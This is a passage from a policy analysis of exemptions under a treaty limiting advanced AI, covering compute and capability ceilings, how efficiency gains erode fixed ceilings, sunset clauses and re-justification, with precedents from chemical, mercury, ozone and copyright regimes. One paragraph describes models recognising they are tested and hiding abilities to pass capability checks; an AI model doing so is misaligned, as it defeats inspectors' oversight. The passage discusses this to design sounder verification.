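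Inference speed is the rate at which a finished model computes while people use it. Aguirre would cap it at 10^20 FLOP per second for any one system, very roughly what 100,000 H100s can deliver. Such a cap addresses a way around the training ceiling, since developers can, within limits, trade training compute against inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training reduces the compute needed at inference by about a factor of ten. If the exchange also works in reverse, a developer stuck at the training ceiling could recover some of the lost ability by letting the model compute for longer on each problem. Aguirre would enforce the cap partly through the chips, which could meter their own use and stop unless a regulator renewed their permission. Because the cap applies to each system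 separately, it would not prevent a company from running a thousand systems side by side.

A ceiling on tested capabilities comes closest to what the parties care about. A treaty could list abilities that no exempt system may have, such as doing AI research unaided or planning long projects outside its field. Inspectors could test for these abilities once a model exists.

Aguirre also proposes classifying systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treats the combination of all three as the main danger. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and a self-driving car mainly in autonomy. Neither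 would need permission before training, though regulators might require a safety case before release. A system strong in two of the properties would need registration, independent audits and an approved safety case, and a system strong in all three would need approval before training began.

For exemptions, generality may be the most useful of the three, because the fear is that a narrow system will become general. A treaty could provide that no exempt system may have strong generality, but generality has no unit of measurement that would define "strong." Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others, and observes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely enough. A carmaker improving its product in good faith could therefore approach the limit, and its lawyers could easily dispute where the limit was.

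These weaknesses suggest using more than one measure. Regulators can use compute to decide whether a run may start, and tests of capability and generality to decide whether the developer may keep and use the resulting model.

### Why a fixed ceiling rises

A treaty's fixed compute ceiling permits more capable systems each year, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. If that compute falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a ceiling of C FLOP yields a model that would have needed C × g^t FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues use g = 3. Over five years that gives 3^5, or 243, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit models that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP when the parties signed.

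To hold ability constant, the parties have to lower the ceiling at the same rate. If C(t) is the ceiling after t years, they need C(t) × g^t = C, so C(t) = C / g^t. The table applies this to a starting ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column gives the time until the ceiling reaches 10^22 FLOP, below which the MIRI draft lets anyone train without permission.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Growth in what a fixed ceiling permits, over five years | Ceiling needed after five years (FLOP) | Time until the ceiling must fall to 10^22 FLOP |
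|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 243-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 100,000-fold | 10^19 | 2 years |
| 60 | 778-million-fold | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.1 years |

A great deal depends on g, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, with a margin of error from roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test fell at a similar rate, about 3.2-fold a year, after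 allowing for cheaper hardware.

Several recent estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6-fold a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and found yearly gains between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median around 10-fold, though it calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain between 16-fold and 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. That analysis includes post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, while Ho and colleagues looked only at the main run. A ceiling has to allow for both kinds of improvement, so the higher figures deserve some weight even if 60-fold proves too high.

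There is also evidence that g is lower at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year. A low ceiling might therefore drift more slowly than a high one. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the main limit in the MIRI draft, so this finding gives little reason to expect much slower drift at the scales a treaty would use.

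On this evidence, 3 looks like a reasonable minimum for g for large general models under present conditions. A treaty that restricted AI research would presumably lower g, by an amount that depends on where the gains come from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of them may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithm research that ignored data would leave much of the drift in place. The MIRI draft, however, lists data curation and data generation among the methods it regulates.

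Aguirre's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues both let officials lower the limits as methods improve, but if nobody acts, the same limits allow more capable systems. Drafters could reverse that default by writing C / g^t into the treaty, so that the ceiling falls every year unless the parties agree to stop it. They could start with g = 3 and correct it from evidence, since inspectors who see the code and results of mid-sized training runs would have a good view of how fast methods were improving. A smooth schedule would still miss sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

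A falling compute ceiling need not hold back exemption holders if the methods that make it necessary also let a hospital rebuild its tool with less compute. But the gains may not reach every field equally. Suppose the ceiling falls by a factor of three each year, while developers of a small diagnostic model become only 1.35 times more efficient. After five years, the ceiling would allow them about 54 times less compute, adjusted for their efficiency gains. That may not matter to a developer who started a thousand times below the ceiling, but one who started just under it would have to stop improving the product or ask for special treatment.

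Once the schedule lowers the ceiling for exempt systems below 10^22 FLOP, the general threshold has to drop too, or a company without an exemption could train a larger model unsupervised. Enforcing a lower general threshold means finding smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at g = 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but finding one with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the ceiling delays that outcome only if research restrictions also reduce g.

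### Objections and replies

A compute ceiling is meant to stop an exemption for narrow tools from becoming a way to train general ones. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold beats human experts at its task but took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023. If a tool like AlphaFold needs so little, drafters can set the ceiling far below the compute used to train a leading general model and still leave plenty of room for medicine. Critics can fairly object that compute is a poor measure of what a narrow model can do. A dangerous virology model could be as small as AlphaFold and pass under any ceiling meant for general systems. A lower limit for biological models would help, though a sufficiently efficient model might fall under that too.

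Some valuable science may still need more compute than the ceiling allows. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer to arrive under his caps, and calls this a real drawback. He suggests that developers could use half of a fixed amount of compute for general training and the other half to make the model excellent in a narrow field. They could also build larger systems out of separate limited parts, somewhat as Soviet engineers could group explosions of up to 150 kilotons each. The 1976 treaty allowed such groups only where observers could measure every device. An AI treaty would need an equally strict rule, because several limited models working together may have abilities that none has alone. Aguirre addresses this by adding up the compute of every model that contributes to an output.

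These limits will not satisfy a laboratory whose project needs a larger training run. The PNE Treaty handles this problem better than the MIRI draft does. It left open the question of larger explosions but required both governments to agree before the limit could change. If officials can raise the ceiling for one deserving project, the next applicant will describe its project in the same terms, and how powerful an exempt system may be will again depend on its purpose.

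Inspectors can start testing a model before its training ends, which helps answer another objection, that by the time a model can be tested it may already be dangerous or stolen. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and the MIRI draft entitles its technical body to request them. Inspectors could test each checkpoint and stop the run when a forbidden ability first appeared. Dangerous abilities might still emerge between checkpoints, or only after post-training, so the tests would have to continue after the main run.

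Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, discusses this problem. A model that hides an ability can pass a capability test that it ought to fail. Compute limits avoid this problem because inspectors count operations on the chips, and the model's behaviour can't alter the count. A treaty should end the exemption if a test finds a forbidden ability, because a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks. If a test finds nothing, the developer may continue under the existing compute ceiling but shouldn't get a higher one.

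## Sunset clauses on exemptions

A capability ceiling limits how powerful an exempt system can be, but not how long the exemption lasts. A sunset clause ends the exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. Lawyers also use the term for a clause that ends a ban. If the parties to a treaty can't agree on renewal, an expiring exemption leaves the ban in force, while an expiring ban makes the forbidden activity legal. The MIRI draft's thirty-day limit on emergency restrictions works like an expiring ban.

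### Time limits on the ban itself

Most thinking about expiry dates in AI treaties concerns the ban itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties states the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

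Several of these treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, have unlimited duration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it by five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to end. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

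Finke sees two advantages in a fixed time limit. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and governments have often used such limits. The main weakness is that the date has no connection to the danger. AI developers who expect a ban to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand, and the parties might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Every interested company also knows when to lobby. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could add two years or end the agreement. On a plain reading, the agreement would also end if they deadlocked over that choice.

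Both problems also affect exemptions. A developer whose exemption ends in December has good reason to finish its largest training run in November, especially if it may keep the model afterwards. Exemption holders would also know when to lobby. But they would have to win a renewal, whereas opponents of a ban that expires only have to block one.

### Stockholm: five years, with extensions

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. A country can register for specific exemptions when it joins. Under Article 4, reproduced in the Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, an exemption expires five years after the rules on the chemical take effect, unless the country chose an earlier date. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, may extend an exemption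 by up to five years, and Article 4 doesn't limit the number of extensions.

Article 4 also permanently closes an exemption once no country is registered for it. The parties have applied this rule to lindane as a treatment for head lice and to six uses of PFOS, an industrial chemical, according to a decision on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. In an AI treaty, the rule would prevent a company from reviving an unused exemption for a system the treaty's drafters did not foresee.

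Most exemptions under the Stockholm Convention have ended. The convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists more than a hundred entries that expired or that governments withdrew, counting each country's production or use of a chemical separately. They range from Chinese termite poison to coatings on European photographic film. Over the same period, only South Korea used the extension procedure. It asked for more time for two chemicals in fire-fighting foam, and the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* records that the parties gave it four more years, until June 2030. Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these foams, but according to a document from the Council of the EU, the country still held stocks that petrochemical plants and airports might need in a large fire.

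The five-year rule is less strict than this record suggests, because governments have also found ways around it. IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, complained in its press release *At UN meeting, governments grant unprecedented continued use of toxic chemicals* that the parties had allowed the flame retardant decaBDE in new cars and spare parts until 2036. The parties had done this by writing the later date into the chemical's listing. In May 2025 they reopened an existing listing for the first time, to permit the plastics additive UV-328 in aircraft adhesives and sealing tape. Many delegates insisted that this must not become a precedent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

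An expired use can also continue under a different rule. India's registered exemption for making the pesticide dicofol from DDT ended in 2009, but PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties* reported that India had received an extension for the same use until May 2024. India presumably relied on the Convention's separate provision for chemicals that stay inside a closed production process. A sunset clause in an AI treaty would therefore have to cover every provision that could permit the same activity, including the research exemption.

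### Minamata: one extension and a final date

The Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury, sets a firmer limit. A country can claim an exemption when it joins by notifying the secretariat and explaining why it needs one. The exemption ends five years after the phase-out date for the product or manufacturing process. The parties may extend it by up to five years, but only once for each product and phase-out date. No country may have an exemption more than ten years after the phase-out date.

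New countries can join an exemption during its second five years only if another country has received an extension, and they too must stop at ten years. The Convention is stricter about new factories. A plant that didn't exist when the treaty took effect for its country can't use the listed mercury processes, even under an exemption. The comparable rule for AI would protect tools already in use without letting developers build new ones under the same exemption.

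The first test came in November 2025. The Minamata Convention's register listed thirteen countries with exemptions for mercury products. Ten of them, including China and Canada, received no extension. Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for more time, and the Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) granted all three requests, but even these countries gave up part of their exemptions. India's original exemption covered every listed product, but the extension covers only a few, such as certain lamps, switches and measuring devices. Bangladesh didn't keep its exemption for cosmetics.

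The three countries' requests for extensions met strong objections. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025) describes the African Group arguing that the requests didn't meet the treaty's criteria. IPEN added that the countries had had enough time, that alternatives existed, and that some of them had received money to help phase the products out. The parties still approved all the requests by the end of the week.

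Four countries have asked for extensions under the two conventions' exemption procedures, and all four received them. Other exemptions ended because countries didn't ask to extend them. The expiry dates still helped, since permanent exemptions would probably have outlasted the need for them. But this record is less reassuring for AI. Many countries registered for chemical exemptions to gain time while they switched to a substitute, whereas the maker of a profitable diagnostic system will want to keep improving and selling it, and will almost certainly ask for renewal. The Minamata limit of ten years is designed for such applicants, but it won't be properly tested until 2030.

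### RoHS: an expiry date that waits for a decision

The EU's *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as RoHS, restricts hazardous substances in electrical equipment and gives exemptions expiry dates. But if someone applies to renew an existing exemption, it stays valid until the European Commission decides on the application. If the Commission refuses, the exemption lasts another 12 to 18 months. ZVEI (2024), a German industry association, explains that an exemption ends on its printed date only if nobody applies to renew it.

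Manufacturers must apply at least 18 months before an exemption expires, and the European Commission should normally decide at least six months before expiry. This gives it a year to decide on an application filed at the deadline. The Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* gives the usual time as 18 to 24 months, so the decision would typically come between the expiry date and six months after it.

Some renewal decisions have taken far longer. The exemptions for lead in the glass and ceramic parts of electronic components were due to expire between 2021 and 2024, depending on the equipment. The Commission received the first renewal requests in December 2019, according to the Council of the EU. Product Compliance Institute (2025) reported the new exemptions in September 2025, nearly six years later. By then, the old exemption for some equipment had continued for about four years past its original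 expiry date.

Technical work explains only part of the delay. According to another Council of the EU document, the Commission's study of a related exemption for lead in solder ran from October 2020 to February 2022. The decision took about three more years.

A holdover rule fairly protects a manufacturer that applies on time from having to close a factory because officials are slow. But it also rewards weak applications, because even a manufacturer that expects a refusal keeps its exemption until the decision and for at least a year afterward. Officials who want to avoid a hard choice can also preserve the exemption by not reviewing the application. An AI treaty could limit the holdover to a few months and forbid any further training during that time.

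| | Stockholm | Minamata | RoHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | Five years | Five years after the phase-out date | Set for each exemption |
| Renewals | Up to five years each, with no limit on number in Article 4 | One, of up to five years | No fixed number |
| Who renews | Conference of the Parties | Conference of the Parties | European Commission |
| If nobody decides | The exemption ends | The exemption ends | The exemption continues if someone has applied |
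| Newcomers | Barred once no country is registered | After five years, admitted on joining only if another country has an extension | Any manufacturer may use a listed exemption |
| After a refusal | No extra time in Article 4 | No extra time in Article 6 | 12 to 18 months |

### Routine renewal in US law

The United States has often renewed permissions that were meant to expire. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times, often retroactively after it had lapsed, and made it permanent in 2015. Tax specialists call such provisions "extenders". Companies learned to expect renewal, so a lapse was usually only an inconvenience. The one exception was the lapse from July 1995 to June 1996, which Congress never covered retroactively.

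Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act resembles an AI exemption more closely because it permits something dangerous for a purpose many people value. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies, without a separate warrant for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

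Legislators did argue about the 2024 renewal. A proposal to require warrants for searches for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. The House also cut the new term from five years to two, so the next expiry date became April 2026. But the same law widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help. An expiry date forces legislators to reopen a permission, which also gives those who want it broader a chance to expand it.

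Section 702 also has a form of holdover, because a special court approves the surveillance programme for a year at a time and an approval can outlast the statute. The government obtained new approvals in April 2024, so collection could have continued into 2025 even if Congress had let the law lapse. For an AI treaty, the equivalent would be a training permit issued the day before an exemption ended. Unless the treaty ends such permits along with the exemption, a developer could keep training long after the expiry date.

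Legal scholars disagree about the value of temporary laws. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen defends them as a sensible response to new risks, because legislators can act before the facts are clear and reconsider when they know more. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), Rebecca Kysar argues that expiry dates in the tax code serve politicians and lobbyists, since each renewal is another chance to raise money from those who depend on the expiring provision.

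Gersen's argument applies well to AI exemptions because evidence about a system may change completely within two years. Kysar's also applies, because some exemption holders would be very rich companies. Limiting the number of renewals would reduce the problem she describes, but companies would then lobby for a new exemption or an amendment.

### How long an AI exemption should last

Five years is a reasonable time to replace a flame retardant, but it is a long time in AI. The parties could instead base the term on how much improvement they are willing to tolerate before reviewing the exemption. As calculated earlier, after T years a fixed ceiling permits models worth g^T times as much compute, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

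Call the largest acceptable increase k. The parties then need g^T ≤ k. Taking logarithms gives

T ≤ ln k / ln g.

For a tenfold increase and g = 3, the longest term is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. The table lists the longest term for other values.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Threefold increase tolerated | Tenfold increase tolerated | Hundredfold increase tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
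| 3 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |

The formula doesn't determine k, so the parties must choose it. If they believe that serious danger begins at a hundred times the effective compute of today's exempt systems, choosing k = 10 leaves a tenfold margin for error. They might well be wrong about where the danger begins, which is a reason to choose a small k. At g = 3, Minamata's ten years would permit a 59,000-fold increase, and a RoHS-style delay of four years would multiply whatever increase the parties had accepted by 81.

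The limit therefore has to cover all the time developers may train, including any holdover. If h is the longest holdover, the term should not exceed ln k / ln g − h. A six-month holdover would shorten the 2.1-year term to about 1.6 years. If the treaty forbids training during the holdover, h matters much less, although engineers can still make a finished model more useful by giving it better tools or more computing time.

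An exemption can have a longer term if its ceiling falls each year. If the ceiling falls by a factor of d annually, effective capability grows by a factor of only g/d, and the limit on the term becomes ln k / ln(g/d). Suppose the treaty lowers the ceiling threefold a year but methods improve sixfold. Capability at the ceiling then doubles each year, and a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years. If the drafters set d equal to their estimate of g and that estimate is correct, the formula sets no limit. An expiry date would still be useful because it would make the parties check the estimate, and because some dangers don't depend on compute.

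Exemptions that last about two years would be hard to renew through the usual treaty procedures. Under the Stockholm procedure, a country must request an extension at least 12 months before the last conference that precedes the expiry date. An AI developer would then have to apply during its first year, with little experience to report. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025) asks for requests to be submitted at least two months before the meeting, which is more practical for applicants but leaves little time to check the requests. The review conference in the MIRI draft would meet too seldom, at once every three years, so a body that sits throughout the year would have to handle renewals.

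Frequent renewals can become a formality, especially if hundreds come due together. Staggered expiry dates would spread the work and make it harder for all exemption holders to lobby at once. The parties could also allow only one or two renewals before a developer has to apply for a new exemption under the full procedure.

A final date like Minamata's is harder to copy. Mercury thermometers have replacements, so the need for an exemption should disappear, but hospitals will still need to find tumours in ten years. A sensible compromise might be to set a final date for each model's exemption and leave "medical diagnosis" on the permitted list. The developer could seek an exemption for a new model, but couldn't use the old exemption for a system that had changed beyond recognition.

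### Expiry day in a hospital

An expiry date can be less likely to hold if the exemption would end abruptly. Suppose a hospital uses an exempt system to read scans, and the exemption will end at midnight unless the parties agree to renew it. If the hospital has to switch the system off, some patients will wait longer for a diagnosis. Its radiologists may be out of practice, and it may have too few of them because it expected to keep the system. Officials who knew this would be under heavy pressure to renew the exemption regardless of the evidence.

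How an exemption should expire depends on which activity it covers. Training a more capable model creates most of the danger that a superintelligence ban addresses, while using an existing model to read medical scans, without changing it, creates much less. The treaty could end permission to train on the expiry date but let hospitals that already use the finished model continue for, say, another twelve months. During that time, the developer could repair faults and security holes under supervision, but it couldn't add customers or enlarge the model. The hospitals could use the year to hire staff or move to a system below the general training threshold.

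Korea's fire-fighting foam suggests another option for equipment needed only in emergencies. A hospital might keep the old system as a backup for a few years after routine use ended, under strict limits on who could run it and for what. The treaty would need to define an emergency narrowly, because hospitals would otherwise soon treat a permanent shortage of radiologists as one.

A wind-down should begin on the expiry date, or on the date of refusal if that comes first. Under RoHS, it begins when the Commission refuses renewal, so every month of delay postpones the end. Starting from the expiry date would give hospitals a last day they could plan for from the beginning and remove the developer's incentive to prolong the proceedings.

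Some exemptions will end because inspectors have found that a system has a forbidden ability, such as doing AI research unaided. Allowing another year of use would then be hard to defend, since anyone who stole or misused the model could exploit that ability. Inspectors would need the power to stop the system at once, and hospitals would need a fallback ready before they came to depend on the system. The treaty could require each hospital to practise working without it, much as hospitals already test their backup generators.

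## Making exemption holders prove their case again

Re-justification requires exemption holders to show that they still need their exemptions. An expiry date alone forces officials to decide whether an exemption should continue, but it doesn't give them any evidence. Congress, for example, kept renewing the research tax credit without making any company show that it still needed the credit.

Suppose a company has a two-year exemption for a model that reads hospital scans. Ten months before the exemption ends, the treaty's secretariat tells the company the deadline and what evidence it must supply. In its application, the company must show that hospitals still depend on the model and that nothing safer would do the job, whether a smaller model, an older one or more radiologists. Outside assessors check the application, question the company and make a recommendation. The parties, or officials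 acting for them, can then renew the exemption in full, renew it on tighter terms or let it end.

When an exemption has only an expiry date, the company needs a favourable vote to renew it, and may get one by lobbying. A re-justification rule also requires the company to supply proof, and the exemption shrinks or ends if the evidence is inconclusive. Even if the application succeeds, officials have a record to compare with the next application. The exemption still needs an expiry date, because a company whose exemption continues regardless has little reason to apply properly.

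### Methyl bromide: critical uses

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and cargo, but it also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, lists three exemptions: gas that factories turn into other chemicals, "critical" uses that the treaty's parties approve, and the treatment of traded goods for quarantine or before shipment.

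The parties set the tests for critical uses in 1997. A government had to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. It also had to show that users were limiting emissions, that existing stocks couldn't meet the need, and that research on alternatives was under way.

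Governments applied for exemptions on behalf of their farmers and food processors, usually every year. *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), from the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), describes how an expert committee assessed these applications, called nominations. The committee started from the amount the parties had last approved. It could recommend the full request, a smaller amount if alternatives would meet part of the need, or nothing. If an application contained too little information to judge, the committee reported that it was "unable to assess" it and asked for more. The parties made the final decision at their annual meeting.

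In the first round, the United States asked for 10,754 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, more than half of the 18,704 tonnes that all governments requested. This was about two-fifths of American consumption in 1991. The Protocol had already cut developed countries to 30% of their 1991 level in 2003, so the exemption would have allowed the United States more methyl bromide than it was allowed just before the phase-out. The parties failed to agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and held an extraordinary one in March 2004. There they limited new American production to 30% of the 1991 level and told the United States to take the rest from stocks. A later addition brought the approved American total for 2005 to 9,553 tonnes.

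American companies already held more than that. They had 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005, according to US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures that TEAP reproduces. The American report to the Protocol listed only 443 tonnes left over at the end of 2005, apparently because it covered only gas that companies had made or imported under the exemption that year. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) still proposed to allow new production for 2006, alongside sales from stocks.

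The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA over the 2005 exemption, arguing that the agency had allowed new production despite the stockpile. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions on critical uses as law. An AI treaty should therefore put its tests for renewal in the treaty itself. Those tests should also consider what applicants already have, so that a developer whose exempt model still works has to explain why it needs to train another.

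The amounts that the parties approved fell almost to zero. The table gives TEAP's figures for developed and developing countries together.

| Year | Critical uses approved (tonnes) | Of which United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 |
| 2015 | 745 | 377 |
| 2017 | 290 | 0 |
| 2019 | 117 | 0 |
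| 2021 | 70 | 0 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |

The total rose in 2015 because developing countries reached their own phase-out date and began to need approval. The only request for 2025 was for 2.85 tonnes, to treat soil at a strawberry nursery in Canada. According to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), governments submitted their last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026.

The parties' refusals explain little of this fall. For 2005 they approved 14% less than governments had requested, but by 2013 requests had fallen by 96%. Many users had found substitutes. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios among the uses that no longer needed the gas. Governments had also agreed in 2004 to produce plans for ending critical uses and to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

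The yearly accounts probably helped too, because they showed when a government had asked for too much. The European Union requested 5,754 tonnes for 2005, received approval for 4,393 and used 2,530. Two years later it requested 1,240.

Repeated review didn't always shrink an exemption. Australia's approvals stayed at 29 or 30 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2023, then dropped to zero. The Canadian nursery received the same amount each year from 2015 to 2020 because Prince Edward Island, worried about its groundwater, allowed no other fumigant. Canada later adopted a plan to reduce its requests step by step.

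### Methyl bromide: quarantine and pre-shipment

Exporters and border authorities use methyl bromide to kill pests in logs, fruit and other goods. The Protocol requires countries to report this quarantine and pre-shipment use but doesn't cap it, and nobody has to apply again to continue. Reported consumption was 7,968 tonnes in 2023 and about 8,000 in 2024. TEAP's 2026 report describes a fall of about 20% over the past few years, which implies an earlier level of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Critical uses started out larger than that in 2005, but by 2024 quarantine and pre-shipment use was about two thousand times as large as approved critical use.

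The lack of review is one possible reason for the difference, but there are others. Quarantine officials may need a gas that kills nearly every insect in a shipment, because a few survivors can establish a pest in a new country. Exporters often can't choose the treatment. India, for example, requires methyl bromide on logs from Uruguay, so a Uruguayan exporter with a good substitute would still need India's consent to use it. Developing countries received money to replace their controlled uses, and had replaced 91.5% of them by the 2015 deadline. Substitutes may also have been easier to find for soil than for cargo.

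These explanations are partly right, but several countries have sharply cut their quarantine use of methyl bromide although the Protocol did not require it. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, after stricter safety rules made companies capture the gas, which doubled the cost of using it. Some exporters switched to phosphine, another fumigant, or stripped the bark from their logs. Part of the reduction came from moving fumigation to India. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, because it had switched to heat treatment. TEAP now considers several alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide for pre-shipment treatment, though controlling some quarantine pests may require the gas for a long time.

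Nursery soil treatment gives a closer comparison, because governments have put much the same activity under different exemptions. Canada had to defend a few tonnes for its strawberry nursery year after year. Only the United States classes soil treatment for nursery crops as a quarantine use, and it didn't have to nominate that use. TEAP put the amount at as much as 1,476 tonnes in 2009. It seems to have declined since, but the expert committee has no accurate figures. Other countries phased out the same use under the critical-use procedure.

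Re-justification therefore probably caused some of the decline in critical uses, though how much is unknown. The nursery case and India's dicofol exemption both suggest that a strict rule loses much of its value if the same activity can continue under a looser one. An AI treaty should let officials classify a training run by what the company actually does. It should also treat a refusal under one exemption as a refusal under all of them until the company has new evidence.

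The official figures also omit some methyl bromide. In 2024 TEAP thought unreported old stocks might total about 1,000 tonnes, and its 2026 report cites surveys that found unapproved uses. The report also cites unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. If much of this gas came from banned fumigation, the phase-out would have achieved much less than the approvals suggest.

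### Digital locks: renewals with little evidence

The United States has also required repeated proof for exemptions from a copyright rule, and those exemptions multiplied. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The locks include encryption on film discs and software that keeps farmers from repairing their tractors. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

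An applicant must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years. Supporters and opponents submit evidence, and the Office may hold hearings. Until 2018, even uncontroversial exemptions had to go through the whole procedure again each time, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Public Knowledge (2015), a consumer group, collected complaints that this heavily burdened people seeking exemptions.

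The Office simplified renewals in 2018. According to Project DISCO's *Expanded DMCA Exemptions Enhance Competition and Innovation* (2018), the Register now recommends renewing an exemption unless someone raises meaningful opposition. The 2026 form, as completed by the American Council of the Blind, calls for a brief explanation of the continuing need. Applicants don't have to attach evidence, and the form includes a note on where to find examples from the previous round.

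Few exemptions have failed under this procedure. The Register recommended renewing every existing exemption in 2018, and in 2024 every one for which someone had applied. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the Office had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents had objected to that exemption, so its supporters have to argue for it again in full and submit their evidence by 7 December.

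| Round | Exemption classes |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 |
| 2003 | 4 |
| 2006 | 6 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2015 | 9 |
| 2018 | 14 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2024 | 22 |

The counts up to 2015 come from *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, an online encyclopedia article. The later counts are of the numbered classes in the regulations, including those in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Other ways of counting give different totals. For example, JD Supra puts the 2015 figure at 22. But the long-term growth is clear from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which compares two exemptions in 2000 with "over two dozen" in 2024.

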